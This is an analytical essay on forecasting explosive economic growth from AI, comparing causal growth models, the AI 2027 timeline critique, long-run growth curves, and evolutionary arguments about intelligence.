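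Computing power raises a similar problem. AI researchers need computers to test their ideas as well as to think, and better software doesn't give them more computers for experiments. Suppose research effort rises only with the square root of software quality. With λ at 1 and β at 0.7, each doubling would then take 2^(0.7−0.5), or 1.15, times as long as the one before. This small change to the model makes progress slow down instead of accelerate. A forecaster might answer that better AI researchers would design experiments that need less computing power or learn more from each one. AI companies' measurements of how much their own systems speed up research may help settle the point, because they show how much R has risen.

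### From research to the whole economy

Better software does not by itself make the economy grow, so a forecast of growth also needs equations for how workers, machines and technology combine to produce output, and for how people use that output to get more of all three.

Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, asked whether economics gives a strong reason to rule out growth above 30 per cent a year in this century. His colleague Ajeya Cotra had estimated about an 80 per cent chance of transformative AI by 2100, which she defined by growth of roughly 30 per cent a year. Economists generally expected much slower growth. In the most thorough survey he could find, every expert was at least 90 per cent sure that average growth in income per person would stay below 5 per cent a year. But these experts had been shown data from 1900 onwards and had not been asked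 to think about AI.

Recent and long-run history suggest different growth forecasts. Income per person in the richest countries has grown by about 2 per cent a year for 150 years, with no sign of speeding up. Over the last 10,000 years, growth in gross world product rose repeatedly. It first passed 0.03 per cent a year in about 5000 BC, 0.3 per cent in about 1400 and 3 per cent soon after 1900. A curve that David Roodman fitted to this longer record implies infinite output by 2047.

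Davidson uses a model that explains both trends, rather than choosing the one that looks more relevant. For most of history, new ideas raised output, more output fed more people, and more people had more ideas. This loop made growth accelerate. From around 1880, people in richer countries had fewer children, so more output no longer led to more people. The loop broke, and growth stopped accelerating. If AI can replace people in both production and research, more output will pay for more AI systems, which will produce more ideas, and the loop will start again.

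This is the best argument for preferring a causal model to a trend. A forecaster in 1880 who only extended the accelerating trend would have been badly wrong about the next century, but one who knew that the acceleration depended on population growth, and saw birth rates falling, could have expected it to end. The model can also predict stagnation. If AI never replaces researchers, their number will probably rise more slowly as population growth slows, and income per person should grow more slowly too. Davidson considers stagnation just as plausible as explosive growth, which he calls "plausible but far from certain".

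Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, set out exactly when such a loop is strong enough. In a simplified version of their model, AI systems count as capital along with machines and buildings, because people can build more of them:

output = A × K^α

K is capital, α (alpha) says how much output rises when there is more of it, and A is now the technology of the whole economy. If people double K, output rises by a factor of 2^α. If they also double research effort, technology eventually improves by a factor of 2^(λ/β). Growth accelerates if the two together more than double output, because there is then proportionally even more to invest the next time. The condition is therefore:

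α + λ/β > 1

With Bloom's estimate of 0.32 for λ/β, growth accelerates whenever α is above 0.68. If people could copy every factory along with its staff, output should double, so α would be 1. The sum of α and λ/β would then be 1.32, and doubling all inputs, including research effort, would raise output about 2.5-fold. Today people can copy factories but not staff, and capital alone has an α of about 0.3. The sum is then 0.62, so doubling capital and research effort raises output by only about 54 per cent. The same equation therefore gives steady growth now and explosive growth once investors can buy labour as well as machines, with no other change.

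Growth can accelerate even if ideas become much harder to find, so the condition for acceleration is easier to meet in the whole-economy model than in the one for software alone. If land, minerals or energy that nobody can quickly expand account for 10 per cent of production, α falls to 0.9 and growth still accelerates, but it does not if they account for more than about a third.

Erdil and Besiroglu also show that growth could be explosive without any new technology. Suppose running an AI as productive as an American worker takes 10^15 calculations a second, a common estimate for the human brain. At the hardware prices they use, that much computing costs about $15,000. Their model then gives growth of more than 30 per cent a year if the economy invests at least a fifth of its output, which many countries already do. But if an AI worker needed ten times as much computing, at the same prices,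 the economy would have to invest everything it produced to grow that fast. Falling hardware prices could make up for this in time, but the model leaves them out.

Erdil and Besiroglu tested the idea behind these models against the past and found that it correctly implies three facts. Growth accelerated while population depended on available technology, it levelled off when population growth slowed, and no leading economy has kept growing much faster than about 3 per cent a year. Some economists think institutions such as property rights explain growth better. If they are right, adding billions of AI workers would raise growth less than the models predict. After weighing nine objections, Erdil and Besiroglu put the odds of widespread automation followed by explosive growth by 2100 at about even. They report that Davidson had tentatively given 30 per cent, assuming someone develops sufficiently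 advanced AI.

In a review of the economic literature, Trammell and Korinek conclude that automating all production, so that machines can make more machines, would greatly raise growth in almost any standard model. Automating research would speed up this change but might not cause it on its own.

*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) divides research into sectors that help each other. Better software helps engineers design chips, for example, and better chips help programmers improve software. Higher output also pays for more research in every sector. Growth becomes explosive if these technological and economic loops are together strong enough to overcome the growing difficulty of finding new ideas.

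A loop that is too weak alone can therefore matter as part of a larger one. Suppose a 1 per cent improvement in software leads to a further 0.8 per cent through software research. This falls short of 1, so the improvements would eventually fade. But if better chips add 0.15 per cent and higher spending on research adds another 0.15, the total is 1.1, and progress accelerates. Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* gives rough odds that each of three loops could sustain acceleration without the others:

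- AI improves AI software: about 50 per cent.
- AI improves the technology of chips: about 65 per cent.
- AI helps to produce more chips: about 80 per cent.

In the main simulation by Davidson and colleagues, AI takes over all software research but only 5 per cent of the work in other sectors. The model then reaches a singularity, the point at which its equations give infinite output, within six years. Real output would reach some limit first, so the result is best read as growth becoming extremely fast within that time. The six years start when AI has taken over all software research, so the simulation does not predict when such an AI will be built.

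### Why other causal models predict modest growth

Acemoglu wrote a causal model too, in *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), but found that AI would raise overall productivity by no more than 0.66 per cent in ten years. That is less than 0.07 per cent a year. His calculation needs only three numbers:

- AI could do or help with about 20 per cent of the tasks in the economy.
- Firms would find it profitable to use AI for about 23 per cent of those within ten years, which leaves 4.6 per cent of all tasks.
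- On those tasks, AI would reduce total costs by about 14.4 per cent.

If firms use AI for 4.6 per cent of tasks and save 14.4 per cent of the cost of each, productivity rises by 0.66 per cent in ten years. The first figure came from studies of which tasks AI could do and of where computer vision would pay for itself. The second came from experiments in which people used early AI tools for work such as writing and customer support. Both could be much too low for later systems. But even if firms used AI for half of all tasks and saved half the cost of each, productivity would rise by 25 per cent in ten years, or about 2.3 per cent a year. That would be extraordinary for a rich country, but far short of explosive growth.

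The larger difference from Davidson's model is that Acemoglu's has no feedback loop. Firms save money on some tasks, but they don't reinvest the savings in more AI workers who then produce still more, and AI doesn't speed up research. Acemoglu leaves out AI's effects on science because he doubts they will be large within ten years. This may be reasonable for a ten-year forecast, but it means his result can't count as evidence against explosive growth later in the century.

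The economist Charles Jones gives a reason growth might stay modest even with a loop. Most products depend on many tasks, and the ones that improve least can hold back the rest. He compares them to weak links in a chain. A hospital with instant, perfect diagnosis still needs someone to operate and somewhere for patients to recover. In *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2018), he, Philippe Aghion and Benjamin Jones showed that such tasks can limit growth even when machines do nearly everything.

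A version of the CES formula that Hanson used for his growth modes shows how strong the effect can be. Suppose AI does a share s of all tasks and becomes infinitely productive at them, while people do the other tasks exactly as before. If the two kinds of task are fairly hard to substitute for each other, output rises only to 1/(1−s) times its old level:

| Share of tasks AI does | Highest possible output |
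|---|---|
| 4.6% | 1.05 times today's |
| 50% | 2 times |
| 90% | 10 times |
| 99% | 100 times |
| 100% | No limit |

A causal model helps explain why Acemoglu's forecast is so far below the explosive ones. Even infinitely good AI could raise output by only about 5 per cent if firms used it for 4.6 per cent of tasks, so cheaper or better AI would close only a small part of the gap. Most of the gap comes from disagreement about how many tasks AI will be able to do.

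Weak links also fit the history of growth since the Industrial Revolution. Machines have taken over one task after another without making growth accelerate in the richest economies. When farmers became more productive, food became cheaper and people spent a smaller share of their income on it, so further improvements in farming mattered less to the whole economy. Economists call this the Baumol effect. It suggests that AI will make some products very cheap and leave people spending most of their money on whatever AI can't do.

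But the ceiling in the table limits the size of the economy, so the growth rate also depends on how quickly AI takes over the tasks. If AI reaches 90 per cent of tasks in 50 years, a tenfold rise in output means growth of about 4.7 per cent a year. If it takes eight years, growth is about 33 per cent a year, which would count as explosive while it lasted. Davidson and colleagues similarly find that bottlenecks don't prevent an explosion if AI takes over further tasks quickly enough. Erdil and Besiroglu complain that critics who mention bottlenecks rarely calculate how much growth is possible before bottlenecks start to matter.

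The same formula applies inside an AI company. If people still have to do 5 per cent of the research tasks, perhaps choosing which projects are worthwhile, even infinitely fast AI can make research at most 20 times as fast. R would then stop rising in proportion to A, and the loop in the research equation would weaken as AI became very good at the other 95 per cent. So an intelligence explosion may depend less on how well AI does the tasks it can already do than on whether people still have to do any of the others.

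### What happens near a threshold

Critics of these models object that the results depend on numbers that nobody can measure well, and that a small change in one of them can turn steady growth into an explosion. Weak links are a clear case. The table above assumes an elasticity of substitution of 0.5. This number says how easily more of one kind of task can make up for too little of another, and at 0 it can't do so at all. If AI becomes infinitely productive at half of all tasks, the result depends almost entirely on it:

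| Elasticity of substitution | Highest possible output |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.08 times today's |
| 0.5 | 2 times |
| 0.9 | 512 times |
| 1 or more | No limit |

Economists have estimated similar elasticities from past data, such as data on how firms replaced workers with machines. But they have no data on an economy in which AI does half the tasks, where the elasticity could be different. Without a number, the description "hard to substitute" is consistent with output doubling or rising 500-fold.

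Other thresholds matter less than they seem to. In the research equation with λ at 1, software quality reaches infinity in finite time if β is 0.95 but not if it is 1.05. But if the first doubling takes a year, the first ten take 8.6 years in one case and 11.7 in the other, so software becomes a thousand times better in about a decade either way. The two forecasts diverge sharply only much later, when the equation probably no longer describes anything real. A forecaster whose estimate of β is close to 1 can therefore still say something useful about the next ten years.

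Defenders of causal models usually argue that when an assumption is explicit, others can at least find out whether it is wrong. Other economists can collect the data behind Bloom's ratio of 0.32 again, and Acemoglu's share of tasks will look too low if firms soon use AI profitably for much more of their work. But Erdil and Besiroglu warn against confidence in their own estimate, because it applies growth models far outside the conditions in which anyone has tested them. Being able to check a number also helps little if the evidence will arrive only after AI has transformed the economy.

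### A public test of the AI 2027 model

A dispute about *AI 2027* shows what such a check can achieve. One of its timeline models predicts when AI will become a "superhuman coder", able to do an AI researcher's job 30 times as fast and 30 times as cheaply as a person. The model uses time horizons measured by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. An AI with an 80 per cent time horizon of one hour succeeds 80 per cent of the time at tasks that take a person an hour.

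The forecasters Eli Lifland and Nikola Jurkovic started the model in 2025 with a horizon of 15 minutes and a first doubling time of 4.5 months. They gave roughly 40 per cent probability to a version in which each doubling takes 10 per cent less time than the last. In June 2025, titotal, in *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*, examined the code and worked out what this version implies. The writer, a computational physicist who uses that pseudonym, added up all the doublings:

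4.5 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + …) = 4.5 ÷ 0.1 = 45 months

The time horizon therefore becomes infinite at the same time, before the end of 2029, whatever its starting value. This holds even for an AI that can initially do only a nanosecond's work.

This also makes the definition of a superhuman coder matter surprisingly little. Jurkovic thought a time horizon of six weeks of human work would be enough, while Lifland set the threshold at ten years, about 80 times as much. With steady doublings every 4.5 months, the dates for the two thresholds are more than two years apart. If each doubling instead takes 10 per cent less time than the last, they are less than eight months apart. The size of that reduction matters far more, since the horizon would become infinite after 90 months at 5 per cent and after 22.5 months at 20 per cent. Yet the original model fixed this figure at 10 per cent, with little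 evidence given for it.

titotal found other problems by running the model backwards. It assumed that AI was already speeding up AI research, and that the speed-up would grow. In reverse, it implied that progress in 2025 was about 66 per cent faster than in 2022. But Jurkovic's own estimate was that AI tools had made progress on algorithms only 3 to 30 per cent faster. The speed-up also applied to the version of the model with steady doublings, so that version accelerated too, although its label was "exponential".

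The most serious objection was that the data could support very different futures. METR had only 11 data points. titotal fitted two accelerating curves to them, each with three adjustable parameters, and both fitted almost equally well. One gave an infinite time horizon by 2030 and the other a horizon of a few months. Adding other plausible assumptions, such as progress that levels off, produced dates for a superhuman coder from less than a year away to never. The fit to past data therefore did little to support the forecasters' dates, which depended on which curve they had chosen and why.

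Lifland and Kokotajlo, who also worked on *AI 2027*, paid titotal $500 for finding mistakes. They dropped one of their arguments for acceleration, which, if valid at all, supported the opposite conclusion, and agreed that a graph they had publicised did not represent the model's typical results. In the fuller *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines model*, the forecasters admitted "important limitations and a few outright errors". Corrections prompted by titotal and another critic, Peter Johnson, moved the time-horizon model's median date, using Lifland's numbers, from August 2027 to November 2029. The forecasters still thought an earlier date quite possible, and argued that intuition combined with a model was better than intuition alone.

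The critique led to a large change because the forecasters had published their code and a written description of their method, from which titotal could work out the equations. Lifland and titotal did not settle whether longer tasks become easier to master at a steady rate. Lifland kept an accelerating curve because he thought the step from tasks of 100 years to tasks of 1,000 years was probably much smaller than the step from one day to ten. titotal answered that the curve would eventually take AI from tasks of 1,000 years to tasks of 10,000 years in about five weeks, and asked what could cause such a jump when computing power, data and staff would hardly change in that time. This is a good objection to using the curve for very long tasks, but a weaker one to using it for the next year or two.

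titotal also disagreed with Lifland and Kokotajlo about what to do with causes that nobody has measured. titotal thought 11 data points were too few to support anything more complicated than METR's own steady trend, which implies a superhuman coder in 2031 by Jurkovic's definition and in 2035 by Lifland's. Lifland and Kokotajlo thought a forecaster had to include every important factor, even if some of the numbers were guesses. Extending the steady trend avoids those guesses, but it requires assuming that AI's help with AI research will never make progress faster than it has been so far.

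## Whether a few growth transitions can support a forecast

titotal complained that METR's 11 data points could not tell one curve from another. The history of the world economy poses the same problem. Hanson fitted his growth modes to 54 estimates of output, but those cover only two jumps in human history, to farming and to industry. Other researchers have looked at much the same record and doubt that it shows separate modes at all.

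| Reading of the record | Growth before about 1700 | What it suggests about AI |
|---|---|---|
| Separate growth modes | Roughly steady in each era, with a jump when farming began | Growth has jumped before, so AI could cause another jump |
| Continuous acceleration | Rose gradually as the economy got larger | Growth should accelerate again if AI restores whatever drove it |
| A single break | Slow and irregular, with no clear trend | One jump is little to go on, so the case for another depends on AI itself |

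Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, thinks the choice between growth modes and continuous acceleration matters less than it may seem. In *A note on historical economic growth*, he points out that both allow an enormous rise in growth this century. On either reading, growth has not been constant, which answers the argument that predicting transformative AI requires exceptional evidence because it would break a pattern of constant growth. Karnofsky finds this answer a little weaker with separate modes, since there is no strong reason for modes to follow a regular pattern.

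### One equation for 12,000 years

Roodman tested continuous acceleration in *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020), which he wrote for Open Philanthropy. Leaving out some details, his equation is:

growth rate of output = s × output^B

Here s is a constant, and B measures how strongly growth depends on the size of the economy. If B is 0, the economy grows by the same percentage every year, and if B is 1, its percentage growth rate doubles whenever its size doubles. Roodman estimated B at about 0.55 for the period since 10,000 BC. At that value, each doubling of output raises the growth rate by a factor of 2^0.55, or 1.46, so the next doubling takes 68 per cent as long as the last.

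Suppose one doubling takes 100 years. The next ones take 68, 47 and 32 years, and the total never passes 315 years, however many doublings follow. With B at 0.1, each doubling takes 93 per cent as long as the last and the total is about 1,500 years. Any B above zero gives a finite total, because the doubling times always shrink by the same proportion. On paper, output therefore becomes infinite at a definite date:

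years left = 1 ÷ (B × current growth rate)

AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends* applies a similar equation to estimates of output by De Long. The result corresponds to a B of roughly 0.5 to 0.75. An economy growing at 1 per cent a year would then have up to 200 years left.

History includes plagues, wars and lucky inventions, so Roodman added random shocks whose effects carry forward. In one of his first 20 simulated histories, growth exploded by 3000 BC, while in others it had not exploded by AD 5000. He then ran 10,000 simulations, and actual output stayed mostly between their 40th and 60th percentiles. When the model started from 2019 output, the median date for infinite output was 2047, give or take 16 years, and the chance that growth would never explode was 1 in 10^69. That implausibly small number assumes that the equation and his best estimates of s and B are exactly right.

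The 2047 date also depends on using the size of the economy and ignoring its recent growth rate. By the formula above, reaching infinite output within 28 years requires growth of about 6.5 per cent a year in 2019. But output had taken 19 years to double, which is about 3.7 per cent a year. Starting from that rate moves the date to about 2069.

Roodman looked for periods that the equation describes badly. When he fitted it only to data up to 1700, actual output in 1820 was higher than in 95 per cent of the simulations. Output in 1870 and 1913 was also above the 90th percentile, even after he added the earlier unexpectedly high figures to the data. Since 1990 output has been consistently low relative to the simulations. Random shocks should not all push the same way for a century, so he concluded that growth in the nineteenth century broke with the past. This favours a distinct industrial transition,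 whether or not there were others.

Roodman's technical paper, *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, shows that the equation does even worse on other measures. It gives a median date of 2175 when fitted to population alone. When it is fitted to income per person, the typical simulated history reaches infinity by 6600 BC.

Roodman thinks the prediction of infinite output shows that the equation leaves out something that matters once growth becomes very fast, such as the time new ideas take to spread or the economy's need for energy and raw materials. In one simulation he added natural resources that growth uses up, and the explosion turned into a collapse. He therefore takes the result as a sign that the world economy is less stable than two centuries of fairly steady growth suggest. Growth could rise sharply, most plausibly because of AI, or output could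 plunge.

Roodman calls his method an outside view, but the equation also has a basis in economic theory. Standard growth models behave much like it if people can invest output in technology and in everything else that production needs. The usual versions assume instead that technology and the workforce grow at fixed rates, so the economy settles into steady growth. Roodman uses his result to challenge the ordinary forecast that world growth will settle at 2.5 per cent a year or less, but he doesn't claim that it should replace that forecast.

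### How good the early figures are

AI governance researcher Ben Garfinkel examined the evidence behind such curves in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020). Many of the curves start from population figures that the economist Michael Kremer compiled in 1993. As far as Garfinkel could tell, Kremer's figures for 10,000 BC to 400 BC all came from one speculative paragraph in a book published decades earlier.

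Economists estimate output from population, so errors in these population figures carry over to output. Roodman and many others use the population estimates of Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones. Roodman quotes their remark that "we haven't just pulled numbers out of the sky. Well, not often." For 10,000 BC, he multiplies 4 million people by $400 each to get a total output of $1.6 billion a year.

Figures for earlier periods are less reliable. Hanson's figure of half a million people around 750,000 BC came from a 1984 calculation that multiplied an inhabited area by a population density. Roodman repeated the multiplication and got 9.65 million.

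An error in the population estimate for a single year can change the whole growth pattern. Suppose the world had 4 million people in 10,000 BC and 400 million in 1500, and that the best estimate for AD 1 is 200 million but could be wrong by a factor of 1.5 either way.

| Population in AD 1 | Average doubling time, 10,000 BC to AD 1 | Average doubling time, AD 1 to 1500 |
|---|---|---|
| 133 million | 2,000 years | 950 years |
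| 200 million | 1,800 years | 1,500 years |
| 300 million | 1,600 years | 3,600 years |

Growth roughly doubled after AD 1 with the lowest figure and fell by more than half with the highest. One source that Roodman used gives an uncertainty of 75 per cent either way for AD 1, so the real range may be wider than in this example.

Roodman tested whether such errors mattered by raising or lowering the older figures, changing the earliest ones most. The median date stayed between 2043 and 2050. This is reassuring about the date, but it doesn't remove Garfinkel's objection, because Roodman moved all the old figures in the same direction and so didn't test the case shown in the table, where one figure is wrong and its neighbours are right.

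Garfinkel also looked at archaeological evidence that he believed economists had not analysed before, including estimates of past populations from radiocarbon dates. Overall, he found almost no evidence that growth had accelerated steadily before it rose in the centuries around the Industrial Revolution. If anything, the best-grounded data slightly contradicted this. When he fitted an equation like Roodman's to population figures up to 1700, the data were consistent with values of B from about −0.2 to 0.5.

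He thought a one-off change explained the evidence at least as well, and suggested why farming economies might have been stuck with slow growth. These economies depended on plants and animals for nearly all their energy. Most people had no education, and hardly anyone did organised research. If most of these conditions changed within a few centuries, growth could have risen once without any earlier trend.

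In a comment on the essay, the AI researcher Paul Christiano agreed that the figures for AD 1 to 1500 were too poor to show acceleration. But he thought discarding them should make people less certain, not more inclined to believe in a single break. The figures after 1500 are better, and they show growth rising over several centuries instead of switching quickly from one steady rate to another. He also suspected that the popular idea of sudden revolutions came from the same guesswork as the early figures.

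Garfinkel answered that a one-off change could easily take several centuries, so a gradual rise after 1500 would fit his view too. Maize and potatoes from the Americas may also have raised population growth in that period, which makes any longer trend harder to see.

### What B has to be

Garfinkel had mostly tested Kremer's claim that the growth rate rises in proportion to the size of the economy, which means that B is 1. Roodman replied that this was the wrong test, because growth accelerates and the curve reaches infinity whenever B is above zero. His own estimate of B is 0.55, so evidence against a value of 1 does not count against it.

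Roodman is right that a B below 1 is mathematically enough for an explosion, but a forecast for this century depends on how large B is. If the economy grows at 3 per cent a year, the formula puts infinite output 33 years away when B is 1, 61 years away when B is 0.55 and 333 years away when B is 0.1. Garfinkel's range for the period before 1700 includes both zero, which would mean no acceleration, and 0.5, which is close to Roodman's estimate. The early record therefore cannot show which of them is right.

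Roodman also objected that people often claim one curve fits history better than another without saying what kind of errors they would expect if the curve were right. Any curve fits if the forecaster can call every gap between the curve and the data an error. His own model specifies the errors, so he could show that it fails in the nineteenth century. He accepted that growth may have accelerated in separate episodes, and gave significant weight to the possibility that these episodes are over.

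But separate growth episodes can also lead to an explosion. If the economy doubled every two weeks, a mode lasting ten doublings would end in less than five months, and a still faster mode could then follow and end even sooner. So Hanson's growth modes and Roodman's curve can both end in extremely fast growth if another jump comes, but neither Hanson's data nor Roodman's can establish that it will.

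### Why growth stopped accelerating

In 1960, the physicist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted an accelerating curve to 2,000 years of world population estimates. They announced, partly as a joke, that population would become infinite on Friday 13 November 2026. Population growth peaked at 2.1 per cent a year in 1968 and has since halved. The world economy stopped accelerating at about the same time. According to AI Impacts, its growth has slowed over the last half-century.

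Before that, the acceleration had lasted long enough to look like a law. Scott Alexander says in his blog post *1960*, which is about von Foerster's prediction, that an ancient Egyptian, a Roman or a Victorian with modern data and methods would each have predicted infinite output in the early twenty-first century. AI Impacts finds more variation in the predicted dates. Extrapolating growth between AD 1 and 500 gives a date between 1700 and 2000, growth between 500 and 1000 gives about 2100, and growth from 1300 to 1950 gives the late twentieth century. An error of a century or two would have been small for a Roman looking 2,000 years ahead, but it makes the trend nearly useless for choosing between 2047 and 2200.

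Alexander, largely crediting Christiano, explains the slowdown by a change in fertility. Richer people stopped having as many children as they could support, which broke the loop between ideas and population. Davidson built the same explanation into his growth model. Women worldwide had about five children each in the early 1950s and about two and a half by the late 2010s. Machines kept output growing but could not invent anything, so richer economies no longer gained researchers as quickly as they gained wealth.

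This account would have predicted some slowdown even if birth rates had not fallen, because people can have children only so quickly, and accelerating growth would eventually exceed that limit.

However, slower population growth doesn't by itself explain the steady growth that came before 1960. Population growth in the United States fell from 2.9 per cent a year in the 1820s to 0.7 per cent in the 2010s, yet income per person kept growing by an average of 1.7 per cent a year, as Roodman points out. This may be partly because a growing share of people became researchers, which could have made up for slower population growth for a long time, though not forever.

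AI Impacts also points out that the long record doesn't show whether growth sped up because there were more people or because the economy was larger. The two rose together for most of history. Lower birth rates explain the slowdown if population drove the acceleration, but not if the size of the economy did, because the economy kept getting larger after 1960 and growth should have kept speeding up.

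If Alexander is right about the cause, another acceleration in growth depends on whether money can buy AI that does the work of researchers. AI could instead speed up research only by helping human researchers. Suppose a new tool makes each of a country's million researchers twice as productive. The country now has the equivalent of two million researchers, but a second copy of the tool may add nothing, so growth rises once and then stops rising. If the country can buy AI systems that do research themselves, an economy twice as large can pay for twice as many. In a reply under his post, Alexander doubted that tools which only help human researchers would be enough, because more spending must be able to speed up research without limit.

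So extending the 12,000-year curve to 2047 assumes that AI, or something else, will restore the loop, while extending the trend since 1960 assumes that nothing will. Data on past output can't show which assumption is right, because no economy has yet been able to buy researchers in large numbers. The forecaster has to ask what AI can do and how strong the resulting loop would be, which Davidson and others study with growth models.

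### A probability from two past phases

Ege Erdil took a different approach in *Phase Transitions and AGI*, an essay for a contest on the forecasting site Metaculus. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is roughly AI that can do most of the mental work people do. Erdil accepted Hanson's growth modes, which he called phases, and asked how likely the industrial phase is to end soon, given how long the earlier ones lasted.

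Erdil used two completed phases, in which output doubled 8.9 times (hunting) and 7.5 times (farming). The industrial phase has lasted about ten doublings so far. He assumed that a phase has some fixed chance of ending during each doubling, but that nobody knows what this chance is. He began with a standard prior meant to favour no particular answer, and updated it on the three figures. He ran this as a simulation, but the result also follows from a short formula:

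chance that the phase lasts x more doublings = (26.4 ÷ (26.4 + x))²

The 26.4 is the total number of doublings so far (8.9 + 7.5 + 10), and the exponent is 2 because two phases have ended. The formula gives a probability of (26.4 ÷ 28.4)², or 86 per cent, that no new phase begins within the next two doublings. That leaves a 14 per cent chance that one begins within two doublings, or about 40 years at the current rate of growth.

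The 14 per cent comes from the essay. The table shows how the result changes with other assumptions, using the same historical figures.

| Assumptions | New phase within 2 doublings (about 40 years) | Within 5 doublings (about 100 years) | Even odds after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil's preferred version | 14% | 29% | 11 doublings |
| A prior that treats every rate of ending as equally likely | 20% | 41% | 7 doublings |
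| Phases can occasionally last extremely long | 5% | 10% | 175 doublings |
| Only one break, at the Industrial Revolution | 7% | 16% | 26 doublings |

The essay includes the version with extremely long phases, which uses a Pareto distribution. Erdil prefers the other version because the Pareto one gives phases of thousands of doublings a real chance, and such phases may be physically impossible. This is a good reason to reject its median of 175 doublings, or about 3,500 years, but a weaker reason to reject the 5 per cent, since physical limits have little bearing on whether the present phase will outlast the next 40 years.

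The last row treats everything before industry as a single phase of 16.4 doublings. This halves the chance of a new phase within 40 years, so the choice between Hanson's reading and Garfinkel's affects the forecast. Errors in the ancient population figures matter much less. If output doubled only five times during the hunting phase, rather than 8.9 times, the first estimate rises from 14 to 16 per cent.

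All four versions also leave out the similar number of doublings during the hunting and farming modes, which Hanson used to date the next mode. Two cases are too few to show whether this similarity is a regularity or a coincidence.

Erdil adds that steady growth today is little evidence against a new phase. The earlier changes were so quick relative to the doubling times before them that people could not have seen them coming far in advance. The economy now doubles about every 20 years, so the first sign might appear less than a decade before the change.

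Past phases also don't show what would cause the next one. Erdil thought that if a new phase began within about a century, there was a 65 per cent chance that AI would be the cause. He reached this figure by asking which technology was growing fast and could plausibly keep growing until it dominated the economy. He went no higher because someone asking the same question in 1400 would have had no reason to pick industry.

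The historical estimate is most useful as a starting point for judging evidence about AI. To move from 14 per cent to even odds of a new phase within two doublings, a forecaster would need evidence about six times as likely if the phase is coming that soon as if it isn't. Erdil thought the evidence fell far short of this, but he was writing before ChatGPT's release. A forecaster starting from 20 per cent would need evidence only four times as likely, and one starting from 5 per cent would need evidence about 20 times as likely. Evidence 20 times as likely would give at least roughly even odds under every assumption in the table.

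## Whether a causal forecast can do without analogy

Past growth can give a forecaster a starting estimate, but the rest has to come from evidence about AI. In 2013 little such evidence existed, since no AI had improved itself much, so Yudkowsky took much of his evidence from the evolution of human intelligence. Critics find this inconsistent because he had rejected other analogies, between AI and farming and between artificial neural networks and brains.

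Some of his comparisons are only illustrations. When he compares self-improving AI to Fermi's reactor, he says in a footnote that he isn't arguing by analogy and just wants to begin with a simple process. His case doesn't depend on the reactor, but it would be much weaker without the evidence from evolution.

### What evolution shows about intelligence

Yudkowsky asks how much a mind gains by using its intelligence to improve itself. A pessimist might say that each equal gain in ability takes ten times as much computing as the last, so the gain is the logarithm of the computing done. An AI that does 1,000 units of computing then gains log₁₀ 1,000, or 3 units of ability. If those 3 units let it do 3 more units of computing, its total gain rises to log₁₀ 1,003, or about 3.001, and later rounds add almost nothing.

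Human evolution doesn't fit this picture. A human brain is only about four times the size of a chimpanzee's, yet humans have landed on the Moon. Each improvement also didn't take far longer than the last. About 3.2 million years passed between Australopithecus, an early human ancestor, and Homo erectus, and about 1.8 million between Homo erectus and modern humans.

Yudkowsky thinks most of the difference lies in how the brain works, which he calls its algorithms, rather than in its size. Natural selection can change an organ's size quickly, so if a larger brain had been enough, humans would probably have evolved much sooner.

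He uses the brain's energy needs to argue that extra thinking stayed worthwhile. The brain uses about 20 per cent of the body's energy. Suppose a mutation lets it do the same thinking with 19 per cent. If extra thinking brought little benefit, individuals with slightly smaller brains would do best, because their bodies could use the saved energy for something else, such as fighting disease, and over time the brain would shrink. But the brains of human ancestors grew, so better algorithms must have made a larger brain more worthwhile. Similarly, people may spend more on lighting when it becomes cheaper to run.

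This suggests that the benefits were still substantial, but doesn't show how large they were. Yudkowsky admits that it reveals little about what a larger brain would gain with the same algorithms. Neanderthals may have had larger brains than modern humans, so the benefits of size may have levelled off recently.

The fossil dates also measure time, not the strength of natural selection. If human ancestors competed more and more by intelligence, the later improvements may have taken far more selection than the dates suggest. Yudkowsky answers with two formulas from genetics. A mutation that raises fitness by a fraction s has a probability of about 2s of spreading through the whole population. It takes about 2 ln(N)/s generations to do so, where N is the size of the population. For 100,000 individuals, the formulas give:

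| Advantage of the mutation | Chance that it spreads | Generations needed |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 6% | 768 |
| 0.3% | 0.6% | about 7,700 |
| 0.03% | 0.06% | about 77,000 |

At 20 years a generation, a mutation with an advantage of 0.03 per cent would need about 1.5 million years to spread, and nearly all such mutations would disappear before then. Brains could not have improved as they did if each step had become that much less useful. But the formulas are about numbers of descendants, and a tiny gain in ability could have brought a large reproductive advantage if people preferred partners who were even slightly cleverer. Yudkowsky accepts that an AI would get no such bonus.

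### Gains that happen only once

Reaching the Moon took more than one human brain. Humans far outnumber chimpanzees and can pass on what they learn. Perhaps the decisive change was that humans became able to accumulate knowledge, which can happen only once. If so, a better mind would not give AI a jump like the one from chimpanzees to humans.

Yudkowsky replies that sharing knowledge also takes intelligence. Chimpanzees that could copy skills directly from each other would probably still never understand algebra. He also suspects that humans have barely crossed the threshold for sharing knowledge, since they have to teach each other slowly through speech and writing, while an AI could copy a skill exactly. If language had already brought most of the benefit of sharing knowledge, it would be hard to explain why the printing press later brought so much more.

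He concedes that going from no sharing to a little might matter more than going from a little to a lot. Growth records can't show which matters more, so he falls back on the view that such a young species is unlikely to have crossed every important threshold already.

The objection bears on who gains from AI as well as how much. If humans succeeded mainly by sharing, their history fits Hanson's forecast, in which the whole economy speeds up, about as well as it fits one in which a single project leaves everyone else behind.

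### When a comparison counts as evidence

The evolutionary argument can answer the pessimist without an analogy. The pessimist's claim that all minds need exponentially more hardware for equal gains covers human brains too, so one human counterexample refutes it, however little AI resembles a human. But Yudkowsky also expects AI to improve quickly, and the human example supports that only if similar causes are at work in both cases.

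The psychologist Dedre Gentner distinguishes the attributes two things share from the relations they share. Early physicists could usefully compare the atom to the solar system, although a nucleus is not hot and yellow like the Sun, because in both a central body attracts smaller ones that move around it. For Gentner, a good analogy carries over a system of connected relations, especially causal ones.

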